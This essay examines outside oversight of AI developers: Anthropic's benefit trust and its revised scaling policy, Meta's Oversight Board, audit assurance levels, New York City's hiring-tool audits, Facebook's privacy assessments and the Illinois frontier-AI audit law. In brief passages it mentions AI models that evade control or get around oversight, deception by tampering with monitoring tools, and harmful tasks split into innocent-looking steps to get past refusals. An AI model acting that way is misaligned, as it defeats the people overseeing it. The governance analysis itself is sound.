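Anthropic has a different kind of safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which cannot approve or block any model. The trust holds a special class of shares, a design that Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) presents as the company's main innovation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its public offering, explains that these shares let the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. They carry no right to profits and no vote on general shareholder matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic intends the trust to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company.

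The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive. Shortly after OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in 2023, an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap for *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust could not remove any employee. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no such power in the prospectus either. In 2023 this limit was a selling point. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether what happened at OpenAI could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not.

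If the trustees believe a model is too dangerous to release, they can try to persuade the directors. If that fails, they can replace the directors they elected, and the new majority can order a halt or dismiss the chief executive. This gives the trustees serious power over the company's long-term direction, but it is a slow way to respond to an incident like the Hugging Face attack.

The trust has also had less control than its majority suggests. Before the offering, loops counted seven seats on the board, four of them for the trust to fill. It had filled three, with Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. Shareholders had elected the other three directors, who included the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the president. With one seat empty, the board could split three to three, and the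 chief executive then had the casting vote. Earlier versions of the certificate also required certain matters to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the director elected by preferred investors. Those matters were listed in an agreement that Anthropic did not publish. Four of seven directors is 57%, which falls short of the 61% threshold.

The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Narasimhan and Liddell also make up the board's safety and risk committee. This committee is closer than the trust to a safety board in the sense used here. Boards normally create their committees by resolution, so a majority of Anthropic's directors could probably narrow the committee's remit without asking the trustees. The trustees could respond by replacing directors.

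### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic has long had a way to get rid of the trust. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examines an older certificate that AI Lab Watch obtained from Delaware. The certificate's "failsafe" provisions, as the company calls them, let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The LessWrong version also points to a clause that gave the trust some protection by requiring five days' notice before a transfer of half or more of the voting power.

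The certificate in force in early October 2026 had no such override, according to loops, who presumes it is in the trust agreement. That agreement is not public, so outsiders could read everything about the trust's power to elect directors but very little about how someone could take that power away.

Fried and his co-author, Idan Reiter, consider this kill switch the best part of the design. They cite Ben & Jerry's as a warning. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission, and who chose their own successors. In 2021 these directors refused to renew the licence of the brand's Israeli licensee. Unilever faced boycotts and lawsuits, and several American states sold their Unilever holdings. In 2022 Unilever bypassed the heavily entrenched directors by giving the licensee permanent rights, which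 they had tried to prevent, and it later spun off its ice cream business.

Fried expects trustees who can lose their jobs to avoid such fights. He told Gioino that they can push the company in a certain direction, "but they can't go too far". This is a concern for AI safety because the decision that most needs an independent body is likely to be the one that costs investors the most money, so the trustees would probably back down on it.

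Under the October prospectus, the seven co-founders will together hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many shares the public buys. Any four of the seven can decide how to vote it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Employees will get another special class of shares, with votes on only a few matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. It adds that Google and Amazon, two of the largest investors, hold shares without votes.

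If that reading is right, Wall Street no longer holds the veto mentioned in the title of Gioino's June article, and the people who run the company now hold a large part of it. Anthropic justifies this by saying that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and they are probably less likely than a pension fund to abolish the trust over one bad quarter. But Dario and Daniela Amodei are also the managers whom the trust's directors supervise, and an overseer should be most wary of an arrangement that lets the people it oversees help remove it.

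The arrangement is meant to outlast the founders. The Standard reports that once most of them have left and their share has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups with three-year terms. Replacing the whole board would then take years, which protects the directors from a hostile buyer or anyone else who wants to remove them.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, shows that a company can withdraw its own safety commitments. The policy used to commit the company to pause if a model's capabilities got ahead of its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic now says it would hold back if it had a significant lead over its competitors and saw a serious risk of catastrophe, but the policy does not commit it to stop if a rival is close behind.

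Under the policy's earlier rules, the board of directors had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before approving changes but did not need its consent. If the directors disregarded the trustees' objections, the trustees' remaining recourse was to replace directors.

The rewrite added some outside review. Anthropic promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, along with a roadmap for its safety work. It also promised to give outside experts, in certain cases, the risk report with few or no redactions. Anthropic chooses these experts, who can criticise its reasoning in public but can't make it pause.

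Anthropic's main reason was that stopping alone might do more harm than good, because less careful developers would continue and set the pace of development. It also argued that the science of testing models was too immature to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could meet the highest security standards without government help. These are serious arguments, but some of them were already available in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge and received credit for it. A promise to stop regardless of competitors matters most when a competitor is close behind, and the rewritten policy no longer covers that case.

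The position in the prospectus is the same. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* interprets it to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

Anthropic at least published its new policy, and critics were comparing it with the old one within hours. OpenAI's committee has its approval right in a contract, which is stronger than a policy, but the two OpenAI boards could amend the contract at any time, and the public would have no versions to compare.

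### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has a private Oversight Board that reviews decisions about what people may post. The limits on the board's powers are public. It is not a safety board for AI models, but it has been hearing cases since October 2020, so it offers six years of experience with jurisdictional disputes between a company and its overseer.

The board's charter lets it order Meta to restore or remove individual posts, and Meta must comply within a week unless doing so would break the law. The board can only recommend broader changes, such as a new rule on political violence. Meta must reply to these recommendations in public, usually within 60 days, but may refuse them.

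A 2023 case from Cambodia shows the difference between the board's orders and its recommendations. The board ordered Meta to take down a video in which the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but did not suspend his accounts.

The board's jurisdiction has grown in steps, each with Meta's agreement:

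| Year | What the board could newly do |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Hear appeals from users whose posts Meta had removed |
| 2021 | Hear appeals about posts that Meta had left up |
| 2022 | Order a warning screen on a photo or video, instead of only "keep" or "remove" |
| 2024 | Hear cases from Threads, Meta's newer text-based network |

The 2022 change is a useful example for AI labs because it gave the board a milder option when removing a post would go too far.

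The board still has no jurisdiction over private messages on WhatsApp, and it cannot order changes to the algorithms that decide which posts people see. When it reviewed Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions. Facebook refused to answer seven of them, including how its news feed had affected the visibility of his posts. Users could not appeal the loss of an account, so the board could rule on the suspension only because Facebook had referred it. In January 2026 the board took its first case on permanent account bans, again on a referral from Meta.

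Changing the charter of Meta's Oversight Board requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the board and a majority of the trustees who manage its money. Meta therefore can't cut the board's written powers on its own, so those powers are better protected than those of most AI safety boards. But Meta can refuse to extend them, and it writes the content rules that the board applies. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. The board complained in April that the company had acted hastily and outside its normal procedure. The charter had not changed, but Meta's rules now allowed many posts that the board could once have ordered it to remove.

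## What an audit of limited scope can show

Four choices determine what an audit conclusion means: the claim auditors test, the standard they apply, the evidence they can examine and the level of assurance. Auditors can lose influence when someone else rewrites the standard, as Meta's Oversight Board can.

Suppose Larkspur, the invented lab, wants an auditor to confirm that its new model won't help anybody make a pathogen. The claim could be that the model refuses direct requests for such help, which an auditor can test in a few days by making such requests. Or the claim could be that nobody can get such help from the model, which also depends on whether users can disguise their requests and whether thieves can copy the model and remove its safeguards. The standard determines what counts as a failure. If Larkspur's own policy allows harmful answers to 5% of the test questions, a model that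 gives them to 4% passes.

Evidence matters because an auditor who can use only the public product sees the model and its filters together, and can't tell how dangerous the model would be without them. Accountants also distinguish two levels of assurance. They give reasonable assurance when they have enough evidence to say that a claim is right, and limited assurance when they say only that nothing came to light to suggest it is wrong. Many readers miss the difference. Brundage and colleagues point to a persistent "expectations gap" in financial auditing, in which the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, though auditors promise much less.

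If Larkspur gets the weaker option on all four, the press release can mislead readers even if every sentence in the auditor's report is true.

A limited audit is much better at finding a problem than at ruling one out. If an auditor gets a working cyberattack out of a model in three weeks, the model can produce cyberattacks, even if the auditor saw little else. If the auditor fails, the model may be unable to produce one, or three weeks may have been too short, so the lab's customers can rely less on this result than its critics could on a successful attack.

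### Scope limitations in financial auditing

International Standard on Auditing 705 sets out rules for financial auditors when evidence is missing. Suppose a retailer keeps its stock in ten warehouses and the auditor can't get into one of them. The auditor considers whether the missing evidence could hide an error large enough to matter to people who use the accounts, and whether the effects would spread throughout the accounts. One warehouse probably matters, but the effects are confined, so the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which states that the accounts are fair except, possibly, for the stock in that warehouse. If a fire had destroyed most of the company's records, the auditor would issue a disclaimer, which means giving no opinion.

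| What the auditor found | Serious but confined | Serious and widespread |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The evidence is missing | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer |

The American standard for listed companies, AS 3105, works similarly, but adds that an auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when the client itself imposed a serious restriction. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, generally won't accept accounts with a disclaimer or a qualification about scope, so a listed company that locks its auditor out of a warehouse may be left without accounts it can file.

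These rules depend on someone other than the company setting the scope first. The law requires an audit of the complete accounts, so a missing warehouse is a gap the auditor has to report. An AI lab that hires an evaluator under a private contract can leave out the equivalent of that warehouse. The evaluator then has all the evidence the contract calls for and can give a clean conclusion about what the contract covers.

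Brundage and colleagues want audit reports on AI labs to list what the auditor left out and why, including any refusal of access. They also want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason. They cite the two accounting standards as precedents, but their proposal goes further. An accounting auditor who lacks evidence qualifies the opinion or gives none, but doesn't conclude that the accounts are wrong. A stricter rule may still suit AI labs, since no regulator rejects a lab's safety report because the auditor saw too little.

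### The four assurance levels

The four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* run from "limited" to "very high".

At level 1, the auditor tests one AI system from the outside. The auditor can send requests to several versions of the model, read the reasoning it writes out, and switch off the filters that block dangerous questions and answers. The company also supplies an organisation chart, written statements and a limited number of internal documents, and the auditor takes most of its statements on trust. Such an audit can support a conclusion like "In three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks." It would miss abilities that take more skill to draw out, and any difference between what the company writes down and what its staff do. The paper counts METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage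 work among the first audits at this level.

A level 2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The company provides partial access to its models' internals, samples of its training and testing logs, records of its computing use, past decisions and incidents, and interviews with staff from several departments. The auditor repeats some of the company's own tests to see whether the results match, and checks that the model under audit is the one customers are using. The auditor could then conclude that the company followed its own release procedure for a particular launch. An outsider would want to know something very close to this about OpenAI's safety committee, and nobody can establish it by sending requests to a chatbot. Level 2 conclusions still depend on the sampled material being typical and the company not lying.

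Level 3 changes the auditor's jurisdiction more than any other step. All of the company's activities are in scope unless otherwise agreed. The auditor may examine any system or decision, talk to anyone relevant, and watch training runs and launches as they happen. In the terms used for safety boards, the auditor has own-initiative power. Someone other than the company must fund the audit. An audit at this level could support the conclusion that the company has carried out no secret training run above an agreed size. Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools, could still mislead the auditor.

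At level 4, several teams work separately and assume that the company is trying to cheat. They make unannounced visits, inspect the chips for tampering, and use logs that nobody can secretly alter. This approach is modeled on arms control, and the paper suggests that the United States and China might one day need such audits to trust each other's compliance with an agreement on AI.

| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
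|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | Perhaps several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Perhaps several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

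The paper presents its costs as loose guesses. But a million dollars is very little for a company that spends billions on computing power, so money is unlikely to be a large lab's main reason to refuse a level 2 audit. Confidentiality is a better reason. An auditor who has seen inside several labs' models could leak their secrets, even by accident, and someone who steals a model can run it without its safeguards. The paper proposes that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, as lawyers and accountants often do before a merger.

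It recommends level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, which is modest given what level 1 misses.

### Why audit the whole company?

An audit can be right about the model it examined and still give the wrong impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

A lab has many models at once, and an audit may cover only the safest ones. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was never on sale, so even a perfect audit of OpenAI's public products could have missed it. A system can also change after the audit, because engineers can loosen a filter or connect a new tool without changing the model itself.

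Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may carry it out when a program divides the task into many innocent-looking steps. A company may also protect its public product well but its stored models badly. According to the paper, at least two frontier labs have had research secrets stolen, and there were probably more cases.

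The proposed remedy is to examine three things together: the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. Hardware is included because an undisclosed training run still uses chips, so an auditor who can account for all the chips can find it.

The paper makes a convincing case that audits of single products miss things. It has much less evidence that audits of whole companies would catch them, since by its own account hardly anyone had tried. A wider scope also leaves less of the same budget for each part of the audit. An auditor with three weeks to cover a whole company would probably produce a broad, shallow report, and the main danger would be that its title falsely reassured readers. The levels deal with this by widening scope and deepening access together, and by limiting company-wide statements at level 1 to how the company handled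 the one system under audit.

The paper's scheme ties how certain an auditor is to how much the auditor examined. But an auditor can be almost certain of a very small claim, such as that the model Larkspur released is identical to the one it tested. That audit would be hard to label under the scheme, because "high assurance" would suggest that the auditor had looked at everything when the auditor had only compared two files.

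### New York City's law on hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City has required independent audits of some software that employers use to choose whom to hire or promote. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), the requirement, Local Law 144, was the first law anywhere to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms. Every year, an employer that uses such software must have an outsider calculate how the software treats people of different sexes and races, and must post a summary of the results on the employer's website. The employer must also tell applicants about the software.

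If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no such limit, so an employer can publish a very low ratio, keep using the tool and still comply with the law. Illinois law, by contrast, has made it a civil rights violation since January 2026 to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in covered employment decisions, as National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains.

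The city's law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision-making". The rules define this phrase narrowly: a tool is covered only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of humans.

Suppose two employers buy the same program for scoring CVs. The first gives the score 40% of the weight and gives an interview and references 30% each. It needs an audit because the score outweighs each of the other factors. The second gives the score and the interview 50% each. It needs no audit because the score doesn't outweigh the interview, even though the score counts for more than it did at the first employer. The law firm Fisher Phillips says employers can properly say that they are not covered as long as human managers play the predominant role, and describes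 this as a loophole that bills in the state legislature would close.

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each, as a keen applicant might. After checking the results and writing to the employers, Wright and colleagues counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

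If the researchers found no audit on an employer's website, the employer might not use such a tool, might use one but consider it outside the definition, or might have hidden the audit. The study therefore can't show that 95% of employers were breaking the law. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for situations like this, where outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Only 26 employers answered their survey, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

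Some employers may have complied by giving up the software. One told the researchers that it doesn't use its tools for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* also found companies avoiding such tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law. Whether that helped applicants depends on how fair the human recruiters were, which the law doesn't require anyone to measure.

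Other employers had a good reason not to publish their audits. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuous violation. A published audit with bad numbers could be evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. This may be why only nine of the 386 ratios in the Cornell sample were below 0.8.

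### What the hiring audits contained

The audits that employers did publish were often weak. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every one they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure looks much worse than Cornell's mostly because it counts audits instead of single ratios, and an audit with many ratios is included if even one is low.

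Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assumed that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group and calculated the best and worst possible ratios for that group. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%. The first assumption is unrealistic, as the researchers say, but even the second leaves considerable doubt about a reported ratio that seems acceptable.

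The law also lets employers pool their data with other employers who use the same tool. A company can therefore post an audit that contains little or no information about its own applicants. If there isn't enough real data, the auditor may use test data instead. Some auditors made up applicants' scores with a random number generator, so their results provide no information about the tool.

This passed for auditing partly because the city left so much open. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The law also places its duties on employers, most of whom rent the software, and the auditor they hire typically can't see the vendor's code or training data. The mandate covers race and sex but leaves out other traits, such as age and disability.

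### The state comptroller's review

In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144 in the law's first two years. The comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports.

Timko and Schmidt summarise the findings in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits and so benefits if employers expect tougher enforcement, but the details they give are specific. The comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with made-up complaints about hiring tools. Most of the calls never reached the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer who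 was supposedly breaking the law.

The agency had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found very little wrong. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data, and how the companies posted the results.

Sources disagree about whether the agency could have done more. *Null Compliance* says that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative, so it has to wait for complaints. The comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the agency rarely tried it. The agency blamed limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations, which isn't very reassuring because it relies mostly on complaints to find them. It accepted ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in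 part, but declined to create a process for finding violations without a complaint.

Whether the problem was scope or enforcement depends on the employer. For those that posted nothing, scope is the better explanation, because the definition lets them decide that they are exempt, and outsiders can't prove otherwise. Better enforcement would help somewhat, since an inspector could ask how much weight the score gets, but a careful employer would have a lawful answer ready. Enforcement did fail at the 32 companies where the agency missed problems, because they had published audits under the law and so the definition can't explain the misses.

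Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive agency with more money and staff under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. If he directs enforcement at hiring tools and the number of published audits barely changes, that would be good evidence that the definition is the main obstacle.

### Facebook's privacy assessments

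Facebook's outside assessor had a much broader mandate than New York's auditors, but still gave the company a favourable report for the period when an app was collecting data for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, finalised a settlement over claims that Facebook had deceived users about their privacy. The order required Facebook to run a comprehensive privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years for twenty years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC).

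At the time, Facebook apps could collect information about the people who installed them and about those people's friends. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, did this with a personality quiz app. About 270,000 people installed it, and Facebook later estimated that he might have obtained data on up to 87 million. He passed data to Cambridge Analytica or its affiliates, which broke Facebook's rules for developers. PwC's assessment for February 2013 to February 2015 covers most of this period. Its next assessment, which runs to February 2017, covers December 2015, when a newspaper report alerted Facebook to what Kogan had done. In both, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to provide reasonable assurance.

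All four choices help explain this. PwC tested a claim by Facebook's management that the company had a suitable programme and that its controls worked. The standard was a set of Facebook-specific criteria that the company had drawn up. For evidence, PwC examined samples that supported management's claim. The level of assurance was high, but it applied to a claim that Facebook had largely written for itself.

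In 2014, Facebook allowed apps to collect data about users' friends, so a control could work as designed while that data left Facebook. According to the FTC's later complaint, Facebook required developers to accept its rules when they registered an app, but did not vet developers before giving them access to users' data. An assessor checking whether developers had accepted the rules would have found that they had, but one who asked what data a dishonest developer could take would probably have noticed that it included data about users' friends.

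PwC found a related weakness in 2013, when it tested Facebook's data sharing with Microsoft and the maker of the BlackBerry phone. It found only "limited evidence" that Facebook had checked whether these partners followed its policies, the New York Times reported in 2018. PwC's overall conclusion was still favourable, and the FTC blacked out this finding in the version it released to the public, so people who read only that version would have learned that Facebook passed but not about the weakness.

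The main explanation here is the claim that was audited and the standard it was judged against. The mandate was not too narrow, because the order's subject matter was wide enough to include app developers. Enforcement also played a part, because the FTC received the full reports and could have asked for more. But tougher enforcement may not have been enough on its own, since each report said that Facebook was complying with the order.

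The FTC seems to have reached a similar view. Its 2019 settlement, which a court approved in 2020, fined Facebook $5 billion and rewrote the assessor's job:

- The assessor has to gather facts and run tests independently, and may not rely mainly on what management says.
- The FTC can approve or remove the assessor.
- Facebook may not mislead the assessor.
- It must report any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users to the assessor and the FTC within 30 days.
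- The assessor reports to a new privacy committee of Facebook's board every quarter.

In 2023 the FTC said that the assessor under the new order had found several gaps and weaknesses in the company's privacy programme that posed substantial risks to the public. The company, by then called Meta, disputed the FTC's case. We would expect a critical report if the wider duty worked. But the order changed both the evidence and the FTC's power over the assessor, and the agency had also become much more hostile to the company, so it is hard to say which change mattered most.

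### The exemption for smaller companies

Congress exempted smaller US companies from one kind of audit, which gives economists a chance to estimate what such an audit is worth. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to check their internal controls over financial reporting. These procedures keep the accounts accurate, for example by making two people approve a large payment. Section 404(a) requires managers to report on whether the controls work, and Section 404(b) requires the outside auditor to check them too.

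The SEC repeatedly postponed the requirement for an outside auditor's opinion on internal controls at companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands, and Congress made the exemption permanent in 2010. These companies still have an auditor for their accounts, and their managers still have to assess the controls.

The best-known estimate comes from *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (2017), by the accounting researchers Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay. They estimated that exempt companies saved a total of $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. But some of these companies wrongly reported that their controls were effective, and those that consequently left the problems unfixed lost an estimated $719 million in future earnings. The researchers also estimated that the companies' market value would have fallen by $935 million sooner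 if investors had known about the problems.

The two losses should not be added and the $1.65 billion total compared with $388 million. A share price that falls late hurts people who buy before the fall and helps those who sell to them, so much of the $935 million moved from one investor to another. The lost earnings are a better measure of harm, but they are estimated with a statistical model of what would have happened with working controls, while the fees are actual payments by companies.

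Fees also leave out the time a company's own staff spend on the auditor's check. When the SEC widened the exemption in 2020 to more companies with low revenue, it estimated that each would save about $210,000 a year: $110,000 in audit fees and $100,000 in other costs. If the same proportion held for the earlier group, their saving would be about $740 million, roughly the same as the lost earnings. This is only a rough estimate because the two groups of companies are different, but it makes the exemption look much less foolish than the headline numbers do.

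Scope is clearly the cause here, because Congress removed the auditor's check and enforcement could not restore it. The size of the effect is less certain. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found in 2013 that exempt companies had generally corrected their published accounts more often than others. But small companies may make more mistakes whether or not an auditor checks their controls.

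Every exempt company saved money, while the losses came from the minority with bad controls that nobody reported. This tradeoff can be reasonable in accounting because a small company can lose only so much money. A threshold based on company size would be riskier for AI labs, since the harm from a dangerous model doesn't depend much on its developer's revenue.

The threshold also gave companies a reason to stay below it. Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009) that some companies near the $75 million threshold invested less and paid out more cash to shareholders, which kept their market value down. If owners will hold back their company's growth to avoid an audit of its controls, an AI lab can be expected to make some effort to count its computing power, revenue or models in ways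 that keep it below an audit threshold.

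## Audit duties in American state and federal law

Illinois is the only American state that requires independent audits of the companies building the most advanced AI. Under a law that its governor signed in July 2026, the largest developers must hire an outside auditor every year starting in 2028. California and New York regulate the same companies, but legislators in both states removed audit clauses from the bills that became law. Congress has debated several audit proposals without passing any.

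### What Illinois requires

SB 315 began in January 2025 as a bill making technical changes to a predatory lending law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*. In May 2026 the state senate replaced the bill's entire text with provisions on frontier AI and passed it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the new version (MLex, 2026).

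The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* imposes the audit on "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A lab that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing would escape the audit, however capable its model was. Counting affiliates' revenue closes a gap for joint ventures. Larkspur, the invented lab, owned 49% of a joint venture with a cloud provider. If the provider owns the rest and controls the venture, the provider's revenue counts towards the $500 million.

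From 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, which publishes a list of the developers that have filed. New York City's law on hiring tools has no such list, which is partly why nobody could tell whether employers without a published audit were breaking the law.

The auditor checks whether the developer complies with Section 10 of the Act, which requires it to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and avoid misleading statements about its compliance. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, such as its thresholds for dangerous capabilities and its protection of model weights. But the Act doesn't set those thresholds or a minimum standard for the safeguards, so the auditor mostly checks whether the company followed its own framework. A company could therefore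 fail the audit for breaking its own strict rules, even if it is more cautious than a company that passes with looser ones.

The framework only has to cover catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The audit would not cover Larkspur's chatbot that encouraged eating disorders.

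It is less clear whether the auditor checks incident reporting. Section 15 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the audit clause covers only Section 10. Yet Section 17 lets developers comply through an equivalent federal law only if that law requires audits of incident reporting, so the drafters may have thought their own audit covered it too. An auditor could probably examine incident reporting indirectly, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

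The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company publishes under the Act. The company may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises, and may restrict notes and copies. These restrictions are sensible precautions against leaks, although an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to write a detailed report. The Act doesn't mention access to the models themselves or interviews with staff. An auditor who gets only documents could support only a low level of assurance.

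Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and can switch to a friendlier one the following year. The state doesn't approve the choice, whereas the FTC now approves Facebook's choice of privacy assessor.

The clause's most demanding requirement is that the auditor assess internal controls in detail, including whether the company has given the senior staff responsible for compliance real authority. If a framework relies on a safety board, an auditor could reasonably ask whether that board has the powers the framework describes. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work, which is fair, although the company chose most of those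 processes.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but must explain the redactions as far as it can. The state also gets the redacted copy, so Illinois officials will normally see less than the FTC did in Facebook's case.

Only the attorney general can sue to enforce the audit and framework rules. A developer that has no audit, publishes a deficient framework or breaks its own framework faces penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. After a hearing, the emergency management agency can itself fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement or to correct a false one. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until 2029.

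### A framework that omits internal deployment

Suppose Larkspur qualifies as a large frontier developer and publishes its framework in January 2028, covering public releases at length but omitting internal deployment. Meanwhile, an unreleased model writes and runs code on the company's servers. The Act covers this model even if Larkspur never sells it, because training it took more than 10²⁶ operations.

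The auditor can find the omission by comparing the framework with the ten required subjects. The fourth subject includes reviewing risks before the company uses a model "extensively internally". The tenth is managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including risk from models that get around oversight. Larkspur's framework covers the fourth subject only in part and omits the tenth.

The auditor must then report whether Larkspur "substantially complied" with Section 10, and describe and explain any material deviation. A suitable conclusion might be: "The framework does not address internal use, as the Act requires. Management told us that it considers unreleased models to be research." The auditor can also recommend a fix. Calling this substantial compliance would be hard to justify, even though most of the framework is there, because it leaves out a whole stage of the model's life cycle.

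The auditor probably can't report whether the unreleased model is dangerous. Larkspur's lawyers could argue that the model's logs aren't reasonably necessary, because anyone can see from the framework that a section is missing. The auditor could reply that nobody can assess internal controls without seeing how staff use the model. The auditor seems to have the better argument, but the Act doesn't provide a quick way to settle the dispute.

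Larkspur must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If it hasn't made any assessments, it may have nothing to send.

The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million because Larkspur published a deficient framework. The company can fix the framework very cheaply.

*In 2029 Larkspur adds a sentence to its framework: "We review and manage risks from internal use as appropriate." The auditor asks to see the reviews. There is one, and it is two pages long. The auditor reports that Larkspur has substantially complied.*

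If Larkspur had instead promised that its safety board would approve every internal deployment, the auditor could have compared a list of deployments with the board's minutes and reported any missing from the minutes. Auditing a company against its own framework therefore strengthens the incentive SB 53 already gives it to promise less.

### The clauses California wrote and lost

Much of the Illinois audit clause resembles one in SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener that the legislature passed in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to hire an auditor every year from 2026. The two clauses share several phrases, including "empowerment of senior personnel".

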